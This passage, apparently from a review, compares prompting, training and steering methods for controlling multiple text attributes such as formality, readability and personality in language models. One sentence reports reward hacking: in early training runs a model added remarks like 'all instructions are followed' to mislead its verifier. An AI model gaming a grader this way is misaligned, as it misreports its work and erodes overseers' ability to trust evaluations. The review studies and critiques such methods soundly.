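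Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the Llama models tested, had a median steering error of 0.452. Choosing random levels for all four attributes would give 0.770, so the model partly followed the requests. GPT-4.1 was slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at getting the amount right, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version.

Side effects improved much less. Llama 3.3 70B had the best median of any model, 0.718, which corresponds to a direction about 46 degrees away from the one requested. Moving in random directions in four dimensions would have given a median of about 0.91. Chang and colleagues also found that larger or newer models in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, and among OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, came closer to the right amount but had nearly as many side effects. This is a more serious problem for prompting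 than Llama's results in the study by Labroo and colleagues, because it persisted in the strongest models tested.

### Harder to read but less formal

Chang and colleagues found that when a prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read and did not mention formality, the text usually became more formal as well. The model did worse on requests that went against this tendency, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. Its median steering error was 0.535 on these requests, compared with 0.404 on requests to change both attributes in the same direction. GPT-4.1, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 32B also did worse on requests that went against the tendency.

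Models may link difficulty with formality because difficult texts are usually formal in the writing they learn from. Chang and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to check whether the link comes from the texts or from the model. Using Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites, they fitted a statistical model that predicts each attribute of the output from the source text and the instruction, then examined the correlations it left unexplained. Many had the opposite sign from the correlations between attributes in the source texts. They take this to suggest that Llama adds links of its own. That is plausible, but the source texts are not Llama's training data, so the check cannot rule out that the links came from that data.

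The unusual requests were harder, but starting from an unusual source text did not add difficulty. When Chang and colleagues drew source texts in their natural proportions instead of spreading them evenly, the scores were about the same, if anything slightly worse.

### Better wording and more attempts

Prompting might do poorly only because the prompts are poor, so Chang and colleagues tried several alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model to propose specific edits before rewriting, or listed edits in the prompt, such as joining short sentences or avoiding contractions. They also tested prompts with and without an instruction to change nothing else, "even if it makes the rewritten text sound unnatural".

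The prompt's wording affected how far the model moved a text more than the direction. Adding specific edits to the prompt and removing the instruction to change nothing else reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, roughly the level of the 70-billion-parameter model with the standard prompt. The removed instruction appears to have made the model too cautious. Some prompts reduced side effects a little, but most scores stayed close to 1.

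This is weaker evidence against a simple prompting fix than it first appears. The comparison across models used prompts that included the instruction to change nothing else, so GPT-4.1 and the other large models were never tested with the wording that gave the 8-billion-parameter model its lowest miscalibration. Chang and colleagues tested the alternative prompts only on that small model, which may be less able than a larger one to use detailed advice.

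They then tried best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions and the formulas pick the one closest to the goal. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, better than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. Its median side-effect score was 0.673, better than the 0.718 of the best single-attempt model. This suggests that the small model could produce better rewrites but was unlikely to do so in a single attempt.

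Further doublings of the number of attempts never lowered the median error by more than 0.031, so the five doublings from 4 attempts to 128 cannot have brought it below about 0.25. The method also needs a reliable way to pick the best attempt. A formula can do this for reading difficulty, but someone who wants a slightly funny email would have to read the drafts or trust a judge model.

### Training the model to reduce the error

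If good rewrites are possible but rare, training could make them more common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards for smaller steering errors. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and each training request asked the model to change only one. A main training run took about a day and a half on four graphics cards. They tested the model on 1,024 requests about 64 texts it had not seen.

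The table gives average scores, which are not comparable with the medians above. It also includes models that Chang and colleagues trained on only one part of the error.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
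| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training reduced the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, and a single attempt by the trained model was better than the best of 128 attempts by the untrained one. When the reward covered only miscalibration, side effects more than doubled. When it covered only side effects, the model nearly eliminated them but did worse on the requested change than if it had left the text alone. A developer who trains a model on one attribute and ignores the rest should expect a similar increase in side effects.

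Almost all of the improvement came from making the requested change. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's running text gives 0.121 after training, but in its table that number belongs to the best of 128.)

The untrained model's low score for side effects is also misleading. It returned the source text word for word in 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2%). An exact copy has no side effects, and its miscalibration is exactly 1 because the text gets no closer to the goal. The untrained model's average miscalibration was 0.986, barely better than copying every text. Assuming the copies scored 0 for side effects, leaving them out raises its average from 0.147 to about 0.169, slightly above the trained model's 0.160. After training, the copying stopped. Training therefore taught the model to make substantial edits without a large increase in side effects, which is a gain, but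 it did not teach the model to avoid them.

The same caution applies to the paper's most interesting claim, that training helped the model control the two attributes independently. Chang and colleagues tested this with requests to change both attributes at once, which the model had never seen in training. These are the average side-effect scores:

| Requested changes | Before training | Best of 128 | After training |
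|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction (e.g. harder and more formal) | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Opposite directions (e.g. harder and less formal) | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

The gap almost disappeared because the score for the same direction got worse, from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposite directions barely moved, from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues read this as improved independence, but in a space with two attributes, both of which the user wants to change, these scores measure only whether the mixture is right. The trained model got the mixture wrong about equally often for common and rare requests. That might still be progress if the model also came much closer to the goals, as it did with single requests, but the table does not show whether it did.

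One rewrite does show the independence they hoped for. The request was to make a chatty Reddit post more formal but easier to read. The untrained model's version began "The aforementioned incident transpired last night, subsequent to the stroke of midnight" and raised the average word length from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which adds about seven grades to the reading difficulty. The trained model raised it to only 1.4 syllables, which adds about 3.5 grades, and cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which takes away 3.9. The text therefore became more formal and very slightly easier to read. Chang and colleagues picked this example because it had the largest improvement in the test, so it shows the trained model at its best.

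### Replies in defence of instructions

Defenders of prompting can object that the models are old and mostly small. Labroo and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and neither study used a model more recent than spring 2025. The objection is a good one for the kind of failure Llama 11B showed, where a harmless second number disrupted the model's use of the first, since Qwen is only slightly larger and mostly avoided it. The objection is less convincing for side effects, which hardly improved between small models and GPT-4.1. A much stronger model might still do better, but neither study gives a reason to expect it.

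Both studies also allowed only a single turn. A user whose text has become too formal would normally say so and get another draft, and this ease of correction is a large part of the case for instructions. Best-of-N sampling doesn't replace this feedback, because the model gets no information about what was wrong with its other attempts. A few rounds of feedback might well do better than 128 separate attempts, or they might make no progress because each correction disturbs another attribute. Chang and colleagues say their framework could cover several turns, but they did not test this.

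Another complaint is that the requests were vague. Nobody told the models that "slightly" meant less than a fifth of the scale, and a person would have had to guess too. Chang and colleagues accept that this explains some of the miscalibration. To limit the problem, they grouped the requested and actual changes into the same bands as the wording, so a model did not lose points for small differences within a band. Vagueness may also explain some of the side-effect score when a model got the proportions of several requested changes wrong, but it does not explain why a text became more formal when the user asked only for a change in reading difficulty.

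The formulas may not measure these attributes accurately. Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare original texts with their rewrites and judge which was more formal, harder to read, and so on. Its judgments matched the formulas in 73% of comparisons for both formality and reading difficulty, 67% for lexical diversity and 84% for length, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from the model's errors, since it disagreed 16% of the time even on length, which is a plain word count. But the formulas also miss things that readers notice. The formality score counts parts of speech, so slang affects it only if it changes the grammar.

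A readability formula can create a side effect that most readers would not recognise as one. In another example, the trained model had to make a news story about a television judge much more informal. It wrote long sentences full of "like" and "you know", which raised the average sentence length from 23 words to 33. The longer sentences raised the reading difficulty score from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6, although the words became simpler. A reader might find the new version tiresome, but probably would not find it three school years harder.

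This objection does not apply to Labroo and colleagues, whose judge compared humour, politeness and the other attributes directly. But their scores measure only the order of the texts, so neither study shows how far a model's output is from the request when a user asks for slight humour and moderate persuasiveness in the same email.

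## The view that combined attributes have to be trained

A prompt describes the text a user wants but doesn't change the model's writing habits. Advocates of training think this is why unusual combinations fail. If a model has nearly always seen difficult words in formal prose, a request for difficult but informal prose works against that habit, however clear the wording. Training can change the habit, either by showing the model texts with the wanted combination or by rewarding attempts that come close to the request, as Chang and colleagues did using steering error.

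Developers have already trained every chat model to follow instructions, so the dispute is over whether this general training is enough. Advocates of prompting think it is, but their opponents think a model also needs practice with the particular attributes, and preferably with the particular combinations.

### Labels before instructions

Researchers trained language models for control before chat models existed. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text in which every passage began with a control code, a label for the passage's source. CTRL learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given the code c, whereas an ordinary language model learns p(x). Given the prompt "A knife", the model continued with a scream under the code for horror stories and with a satisfied customer's review under the code for product reviews.

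The labels took almost no work to produce, because Keskar and colleagues took them from web addresses and the names of datasets. But each source fixes many attributes at once. The label for reviews sets the tone and vocabulary as well as the subject, and the user cannot choose them separately. Keskar and colleagues also tried combining labels that had not occurred together in training. Combining the label for a diet forum with labels for translation between English and German produced coherent translated lines. They showed this with a few examples and did not measure how often it worked.

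Instructions later replaced control codes, because a user can name an attribute in a sentence even if nobody has labelled it. Recent training methods use labels again, now with measured levels or long lists of constraints.

### A hundred thousand dialogues

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples, and few people have written dialogues labelled by personality. The *BIG5-CHAT* team therefore manufactured 100,000 of them:

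1. They fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 8B, one per Big Five trait, on 846,304 Facebook posts paired with their authors' trait scores. Each copy learned to write like someone high or low in its trait.
2. They took 10,000 social scenarios from an existing collection of dialogues and had a base model write a reply. At each word, they added the specialist copy's scores for the possible next words to the base model's own. This is decoding-time control, used here to make training data.
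3. They repeated this for the high and low level of each trait, which gave ten replies per scenario.

To check the specialists, the team trained a classifier to recognise trait levels. It identified the intended level in 80.4% of the specialists' posts and 59.2% of posts that GPT-4o mini wrote from a description of the trait (guessing would give 50%). But the classifier was trained on the same Facebook data as the specialists, so its results were probably biased towards their style.

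The team then trained Llama 3 8B and 70B on the dialogues, separately using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The second method uses pairs of replies to the same message and trains the model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. For high openness, the preferred reply came from a very open speaker and the rejected one from a speaker low in openness. The table gives the difference between average scores at the high and low settings on two personality questionnaires, where the largest possible difference is 4.

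| Model and questionnaire | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BFI | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, IPIP-NEO | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, BFI | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, IPIP-NEO | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Training beat prompting in three rows out of four, but never by more than 0.3 points. On the 70B model, nearly all the gain came from the low settings, because prompting had already pushed the high ones to the top of the scale. The trained models also received the trait and its level in words, so training was used in addition to a written instruction.

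The same dialogues had much less effect when the team put ten of them in the prompt as examples. The distance for the 70B model on BFI was 1.9, well below the 3.4 with a plain instruction. This supports the claim that examples work better as training data than in a prompt, though it does not show that a model needs them.

*BIG5-CHAT* does not test combinations of traits. Every dialogue sets one trait high or low, and the tests cover one trait at a time, which the paper lists as a limitation. Its results are evidence that training can strengthen a single trait slightly more than a prompt does.

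### Numbers as inputs

Nguyen, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Objective Linguistic Control of Large Language Models*, introduced MCTune, an easy way to label combinations. They took existing pairs of instructions and answers and measured 14 properties of each answer, such as the number of words, the number of different verbs and reading ease. For each example, they picked one to five of these properties at random and added their measured values to the instruction as targets. The answer always meets the targets because they were measured from it. The random selection was meant to teach the model to handle any set of properties.

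After this training, Llama 2 7B followed the targets closely in the samples printed in the paper. For example, when asked to define inflation in 54 words with 9 verbs, 8 of them different, it used 56 words and matched both verb targets. A longer version had 113 words for a target of 109, but it wrongly described raising prices on purpose as deflation. Nguyen and colleagues describe the control as loose overall and say the model struggles to hit exact values.

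The trained model came closer to its targets than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had only a prompt. But so did a copy of Llama 2 7B that the team had fine-tuned on the same answers without targets. Some of the advantage must therefore come from training on the kind of answer used in the test. The trained model's error also grew as the team moved the targets further from the measurements of a real answer. A model that had mainly learned which values usually go together would show the same pattern.

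Elgaar and Amiri (2024), in *LingGen*, raised the number of attributes to 40. A small additional network turns the requested values into a single vector and adds it to the marker at the start of the text. They hide some of the attributes in each training example so that the model works with any subset. They draw the hidden share x, between 0 and 1, from a density proportional to 1/(1 + x)⁶, which favours small shares. About three quarters of the examples show at least 28 of the 40 attributes, and about a tenth show fewer than 20.

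The main measure is the squared error per attribute, with each attribute rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, two unrelated texts from the same collection have an average squared difference of 2, since each contributes a variance of 1. An error of 2 therefore means no control. The table includes PTG, a rival method that also learns a representation of the targets.

| Attributes requested | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
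|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingGen | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| PTG | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| MCTune on Llama 2 7B | 3.15 | 2.39 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 2.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 4.22 | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.36 | 3.11 |
| OPT-350M, no control | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 |

LingGen had the lowest error at every number of attributes except 40, where PTG did better, even though its base model, OPT-350M, has 200 times fewer parameters than the prompted Llama. Its average error of 1.08 still means that it typically missed by about one standard deviation. A few difficult attributes probably account for much of that error, because LingGen missed the requested word count by only 1.8 words on average.

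Prompting works better than these results suggest. Llama's word counts were off by 10.4 words, compared with 14.1 for the uncontrolled model, so the request had an effect. It did worst on measures like the age at which people typically learn the words in a text, and few human writers could hit a numerical target for that either.

LingGen's error fell as the number of attributes rose, which is the opposite of what usually happens when users add instructions. This is probably because Elgaar and Amiri took each set of targets from one real text. Forty measurements of the same text help determine one another. For example, the total number of words and the number of sentences together fix the average sentence length. But this also means that the test included only combinations a writer had already produced. Control was worse when attributes conflicted, as when setting the share of different words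 made it harder for LingGen to hit a target for length or readability.

### Thirteen constraints per instruction

Both methods use numbers that a program can compute. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also worked backwards from existing text, but included constraints in ordinary language. It started with about 30,000 responses. Programs listed each response's formal properties, such as its number of paragraphs, while a language model proposed softer ones, such as a polite tone, and the team discarded any that the response did not meet. Language models then wrote suitable constraints into the original instruction. Several models answered the new instruction, and a vote among models picked the best answer. The resulting examples average 13.4 constraints each, and the whole set cost about $175.

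Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these examples, then used reinforcement learning with the share of constraints met as the reward. The table shows the joint success rate in percent as the number of constraints rises.

| Constraints | 5 | 10 | 15 | All (15 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's own chat version | 15.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned on *RECAST* examples | 18.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
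| With reinforcement learning added | 17.0 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 22.0 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 |

At the hardest level, training nearly doubled the joint rate, but more than 93% of responses still broke at least one constraint. The paper's headline average for the final model is about 32%, but that includes separate rates for each type of constraint, and the joint rate alone averages 10.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model with no training on this dataset, did better at every level.

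The gain was larger for constraints that only a judge can check, such as style and tone. At the hardest level, the share of responses that met all of these rose from 37% to 53%, while the share that met all the rule-checked ones rose from 6% to 10%. This is the most encouraging result for someone who wants a particular mixture of styles, but GPT-4o was the judge, and judge models tend to pass constraints that a response only partly meets. The test instructions also come from the same dataset as the training examples. However, the final model also scored 61.8% on FollowBench, compared with 55.4% for a model fine-tuned on the original responses, so the improvement was not just familiarity with that dataset.

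He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, relied more on people. Human experts wrote 1,645 test conversations, each with a rubric, a checklist of up to 20 criteria. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed. For training, the team at Meta built three components:

- **A rubric generator.** They fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert rubrics so that it could write rubrics for new prompts.
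- **A verifier.** They trained another copy of the model on expert verdicts. Its agreement with people (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.515 to 0.728.
- **A reward.** Maverick answered the prompts, and reinforcement learning gave it 1 if the verifier passed every criterion and 0 otherwise.

The share of test responses that met the whole rubric rose 6.7 points, from 51.4% to 58.1%. The largest improvement, 9.1 points, was on instructions a developer sets for an entire conversation. GPT-5 scored 77.9% with no special training on these rubrics, so here too using a stronger model helped more than the additional training did.

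The two teams disagree about rewards. Guo and colleagues gave partial credit, while He and colleagues report that it lowered their average to 53.6, from 58.1 with an all-or-nothing reward. However, partial credit did better on conversations where instructions carry over from earlier turns (64.4 against 56.4), and the average they report for a mixture of the two rewards, 55.7, does not match its three category scores, which average 52.8. The best reward may depend on the difficulty of the task. Maverick met the whole rubric about half the time before training, so it often earned an all-or-nothing reward. If a model succeeds on only 4% of instructions, nearly all its attempts would score 0, and reinforcement learning could not favour the better ones.

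### The same five traits, prompted and trained

A fair test would give prompted and trained models the same combinations. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) comes closest, with random profiles that set each of the five personality traits between 0 and 100. It trains a small network to turn the five scores into 64 vectors, which are placed before the text and processed by the model like words. The network learns from about 46,000 examples of dialogue and online comments, and also from questionnaires filled in by a formula that computes how a person with the requested scores would answer. A second stage uses preference training to make the dialogue more natural.

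The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Questionnaire error is on a scale of 0 to 100, and answering 50 for every trait would give an error of 28.9. For trait accuracy, people read a conversation between two simulated speakers and chose the speaker who showed more of a trait, so guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Questionnaire error | Trait accuracy (%) | Naturalness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
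| Prompting | 20.7 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| FATE-5 | 10.5 | 78.7 | 67.8 |
| PsychAdapter (trained) | 28.8 | 71.2 | 53.6 |
| DPG (trained) | 28.5 | 69.9 | 66.2 |
| Activation steering | 28.8 | 78.5 | 20.2 |

FATE-5 halved the questionnaire error, but readers of the conversations noticed much less of a difference. Chance could easily produce the 5.4-point gap in trait accuracy, because each method received only about 190 usable judgments if the raters divided their work evenly. Readers also found the prompted conversations more natural. The gain was larger with judge models, from 63.7% to 75.3%, although a simpler prompt that only listed the numbers reached 69.0%.

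The questionnaire result has another weakness. Cho and colleagues tested the model on questionnaires it had not seen, but one of them is a revised version of a questionnaire from the training set. A method that learns to fill in personality questionnaires should be good at filling in similar ones.

The results for the other two trained methods count more strongly against this view. These methods learned from the same dialogue examples but not the questionnaires. Their error on the questionnaires was no lower than that of answering 50 every time, while prompting reduced that error by more than a quarter. When Cho and colleagues removed the questionnaires from their own method's training data, its trait accuracy fell to 51.3%, barely above guessing. One possible reason is that only the questionnaires covered random combinations of all five traits. Most of the dialogues come from *BIG5-CHAT*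 and vary one trait, and the online comments have the trait profiles of real people.

Other comparisons also give conflicting results. *Fusian* (2026) asked Qwen3 14B for graded levels of Myers-Briggs personality traits and found that the better prompting method achieved a correlation of only 0.35 with the requested levels. Methods that changed the weights did clearly better. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that prompting worked better than supervised fine-tuning on a questionnaire for single Big Five traits. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found that a simple prompt could produce even the unusual combination of high extraversion and high neuroticism. Extraversion rose from about 3.9 to 4.5 out of 5, and neuroticism from about 2.0 to 4.5.

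### The price of labels

How well training works depends on how well each attribute can be measured. LingGen needs a program to measure every attribute, so adding an attribute means writing a new program and training again. For attributes like humour, developers have to use a judge model instead, and the model being trained may learn to score well without showing the attribute. In early runs, He and colleagues' model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses to mislead the verifier, and the researchers had to add criteria that penalised such remarks.

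Keskar, Nguyen, Elgaar and Guo, with their colleagues, all labelled existing texts with the attributes those texts already had. This takes little effort and guarantees that each combination is possible. A less obvious drawback is that common combinations fill the training set and rare ones hardly appear, although rare combinations are the main reason for training.

Training can also bring unwanted changes. *BIG5-CHAT* reports that fine-tuned models reproduce the correlations between traits in real people more accurately than prompted models do. This helps if the aim is realism, but it may make an unusual personality harder to produce. The traits also affected other abilities. Llama 3 70B averaged 59.8% on two mathematics tests without a personality, and 22.1% after preference training for high neuroticism. Prompting for the same trait lowered the average to 29.1%, while supervised fine-tuning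 barely changed it (59.4%), so the harm depends on the method and is not limited to training.

Even training on a combination of attributes can weaken control of each one. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) fine-tuned models to control sentiment and topic together. At their best, these models controlled each attribute less well than models trained for that attribute alone.

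The published gains may also be somewhat overstated. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) retested 12 systems, including CTRL, using the same data and measures for all of them. The results differed substantially from those originally reported, and most were worse. MCTune outperformed other methods in its creators' tests, but did worse than no control when Elgaar and Amiri applied it to their 40 attributes.

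The last objection is that training may be unnecessary even where prompting falls short. In *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), activation steering scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, against 9.61 for supervised fine-tuning.

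## The view that control should be added while the model writes

Advocates of steering and decoding-time control would give users a separate dial for each attribute. Someone who finds a draft email slightly too jokey could then turn the humour down a little and leave everything else alone. Steering changes the model's internal activity as it writes, decoding-time control changes its next-word probabilities, and neither changes its weights. In principle, the user could set each dial to any strength, so six dials would cover every combination of six attributes.

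Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, gave two reasons to prefer a dial to a written instruction. Words are vague about how much of an attribute a text should have, and an instruction can backfire, since "do not mention cats" may make the model more likely to mention them. A prompt can also contain a number, as in the experiments by Labroo and colleagues, but the model has to interpret that number, whereas a dial acts on the model directly.

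### Why two dials can interfere

The simplest steering vectors are differences between two averages, like DiffMean's in AxBench. To add humour with such a vector z, an engineer replaces the model's activity a with

a′ = a + αz

where α is the dial.

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, computed such vectors from 100 pairs of texts. In each pair, the model wrote one text after a prompt describing the wanted tone and the other after a prompt for a different tone. This method therefore can't produce a useful vector for a tone that the model fails to produce when prompted.

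Adding the vectors for two attributes works properly only if the vectors are at right angles. Suppose the vectors for humour and formality each have length 1 and point partly against each other, with a cosine of −0.5. Adding both moves the activity only 0.5 in each direction. To get the full movement, the engineer must double both vectors, which makes the total push twice as long as for one attribute, and longer pushes tend to damage the text. If the cosine is +0.5 instead, turning up humour also raises formality by half as much.

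Oozeer and colleagues averaged the vectors for this baseline, which keeps the combined vector short but weakens each attribute. They quote van der Weij and colleagues, who found in 2024 that adding vectors for several attributes was "largely unsuccessful".

### K-Steering and its gradient

The best direction for humour may also depend on what the model is writing at the moment. K-Steering, the method that Oozeer and colleagues propose, recomputes the direction each time. They train a small neural network to recognise all the attributes from the model's activity, with one score per attribute. They then define a loss L, which is the average score of the unwanted attributes minus the average score of the wanted ones, and change the activity to

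a′ = a − α∇L

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, so subtracting it raises the scores of the wanted attributes.

A single step still averages one direction per attribute, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. However, each direction here fits the model's current activity. The directions can change over several steps, but the main experiments used only one.

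Oozeer and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, using one set of questions that can be answered in six conversational tones and another that can be answered in ten debating styles. They compared it with averaged difference vectors and with Deep Causal Transcoding (DCT), which learns 256 vectors and then matches them to the attributes. For every method and combination, they searched for the greatest strength at which GPT-4o mini still judged the text coherent.

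A separate classifier measured how much steering raised the probability of the requested tones. The table averages its results over the three models.

| Average rise in probability | One tone | Two tones | Three tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged difference vectors | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| DCT | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| K-Steering | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Highest possible | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The last row follows from how the classifier works. Its probabilities for the six tones add up to 1, so three requested tones can average at most 1/3, and without steering the average over all combinations is 1/6. K-Steering's falling numbers therefore don't mean that it loses control as tones are added. It achieved 40% of the possible rise with one tone, 47% with two and 46% with three, while the difference vectors fell to 14% with three. (The paper says K-Steering beat or tied the baselines everywhere,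 but on Mistral with two tones the difference vectors did better, by 0.12 to 0.09.)

The effect on the text is less clear, because the classifier measures the model's internal activity, not its words. In each of 15 settings, Oozeer and colleagues took the combination with the largest gap between K-Steering and the difference vectors in the classifier's results, and had a judge model compare the texts. The judge rated K-Steering better in 10 of the 15 cases, but in only two of the five with three attributes. When they steered all the layers of Llama 3.2 3B at once, neither method was clearly better. The main comparisons also leave out prompting, so they show which kind of steering works better but don't establish whether a user should steer at all.

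### MAT-Steer and its gates

Another remedy keeps one vector per attribute but learns where to apply it. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, call their method MAT-Steer. It changes the activity at each word to

a′ = a + G₁(a)θ₁ + … + G_T(a)θ_T

where θ is the vector for an attribute and G is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current activity. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the".

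The team trains the vectors and gates together, mainly to make the activity on bad examples resemble the activity on good ones. Penalties keep the gates closed on good examples and mostly closed on bad ones, so that few vectors act on any one word. Another penalty, on the squared cosine between vectors, pushes them towards right angles. The method then rescales the changed activity to its original length.

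The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. LITO is the strongest of the earlier steering methods tested.

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.3 | 51.3 | 56.5 |
| Preference training | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LITO | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
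| MAT-Steer with examples in the prompt | 62.7 | 58.3 | 63.5 |

A single steered model improved on all three sets, which is evidence that the vectors did not cancel out. But each set scores only one attribute, so the table does not show how often an answer is truthful, harmless and unbiased at once. A test on written answers came closer to measuring a combination of attributes. GPT-4 rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the test compared the average ratings, which can hide a failure on one attribute. MAT-Steer had the higher average in 67.6% of comparisons with prompting by example and 55.8% of those with LITO.

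The gates seem to matter more than the right angles. On the truthfulness questions, the main training goal alone gave 53.8%. Adding the penalty that keeps gates mostly closed on bad examples raised this to 56.7%, while adding the right-angle penalty instead raised it only to 54.4%. This comparison may undervalue the right angles, since they are meant to protect the other attributes, which these questions do not measure.

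A more basic limitation of MAT-Steer for the slightly funny email is that its formula doesn't let the user set how strongly to change each attribute. The gates determine how far each attribute moves from bad to good. This suits truthfulness, where more is better, but the user may want only a little humour.

### Mixing next-word probabilities

Decoding-time control keeps the dials and puts them at the model's output. In the model arithmetic of Dekoninck and colleagues, several models each propose probabilities for the next word. They may be a single model with different prompts, such as "write formally" and "be funny". If Qᵢ(x) is the probability that model i gives to word x, and λᵢ is the weight on that model, the combined probability is

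P(x) ∝ Q₁(x)^(λ₁/Λ) × … × Qₙ(x)^(λₙ/Λ), where Λ = λ₁ + … + λₙ.

This is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Among all distributions, it has the smallest weighted total distance from the models' distributions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose an email about a delay could begin with any of three words:

| | "Unfortunately" | "Sadly" | "Alas" |
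|---|---|---|---|
| Formal model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Funny model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Equal weights | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Formal weighted 3 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Union | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With equal weights, the most likely word is the compromise that neither model ranks first. Changing one attribute's weight also changes the other's share, because the formula divides by the total weight. For example, raising the weight on formality from 1 to 3 cuts humour's share from a half to a quarter.

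A compromise may not suit an unusual combination, which might need a word that is typical of one attribute but unlikely under the other. For such cases, Dekoninck and colleagues added the union operator in the last row, which gives each word the higher of its two probabilities before rescaling. In one of their examples, a model had to explain UFOs as both a human and an alien. A prompt asking for both produced an alien, the geometric mean produced mostly a human, and the union produced a mix of the two. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure how often the union works.

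Negative weights can push an attribute further than a prompt does. Suppose an ordinary model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.2 and "Sure" 0.8, while a prompt for formality makes both 0.5. The formula "twice the formal model minus the ordinary one" squares the formal probabilities and divides them by the ordinary ones. After the results are rescaled to sum to 1, "Certainly" has a probability of 0.8.

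Dekoninck and colleagues tested the weights on 1,000 tasks, using formulas that combined several attributes. As they raised one weight at a time, classifier scores for the corresponding attribute rose smoothly, in most cases almost in a straight line. The text stayed nearly as fluent as prompted text. This is better evidence of fine-grained control than most prompting studies offer, but it doesn't show whether the other attributes stayed the same. Running up to four models for each word would be slow, but a shortcut that checks several words at once cut the time per word from 97 to about 46 milliseconds, compared with 25 for one model.

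### Mixing, then revising

*C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to write a first draft, then revises that draft. It covers 17 attributes: six emotions, five styles, two tones and four topics. The user sets a target between 0 and 1 for each wanted attribute, such as 0.9 for joy. C3TG combines versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on texts with particular attributes, so it still requires training.

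Classifiers then measure the attributes of the draft. Let Cᵢ be the measured level and Tᵢ the target. The system tries to reduce

E = Σ αᵢ|Cᵢ(new) − Tᵢ| + Σ βⱼ|Cⱼ(new) − Cⱼ(previous)|

The first sum measures distance from the targets. The second, the conflict penalty, counts changes in attributes that the revision was not meant to change. If a revision moves humour 0.2 closer to its target but shifts formality by 0.2, the gain and the penalty cancel out when the weights are equal. Another copy of Llama 2 turns the measurements into rewriting instructions, for example to raise humour slightly and keep the theme of courage. The system repeats this in three stages.

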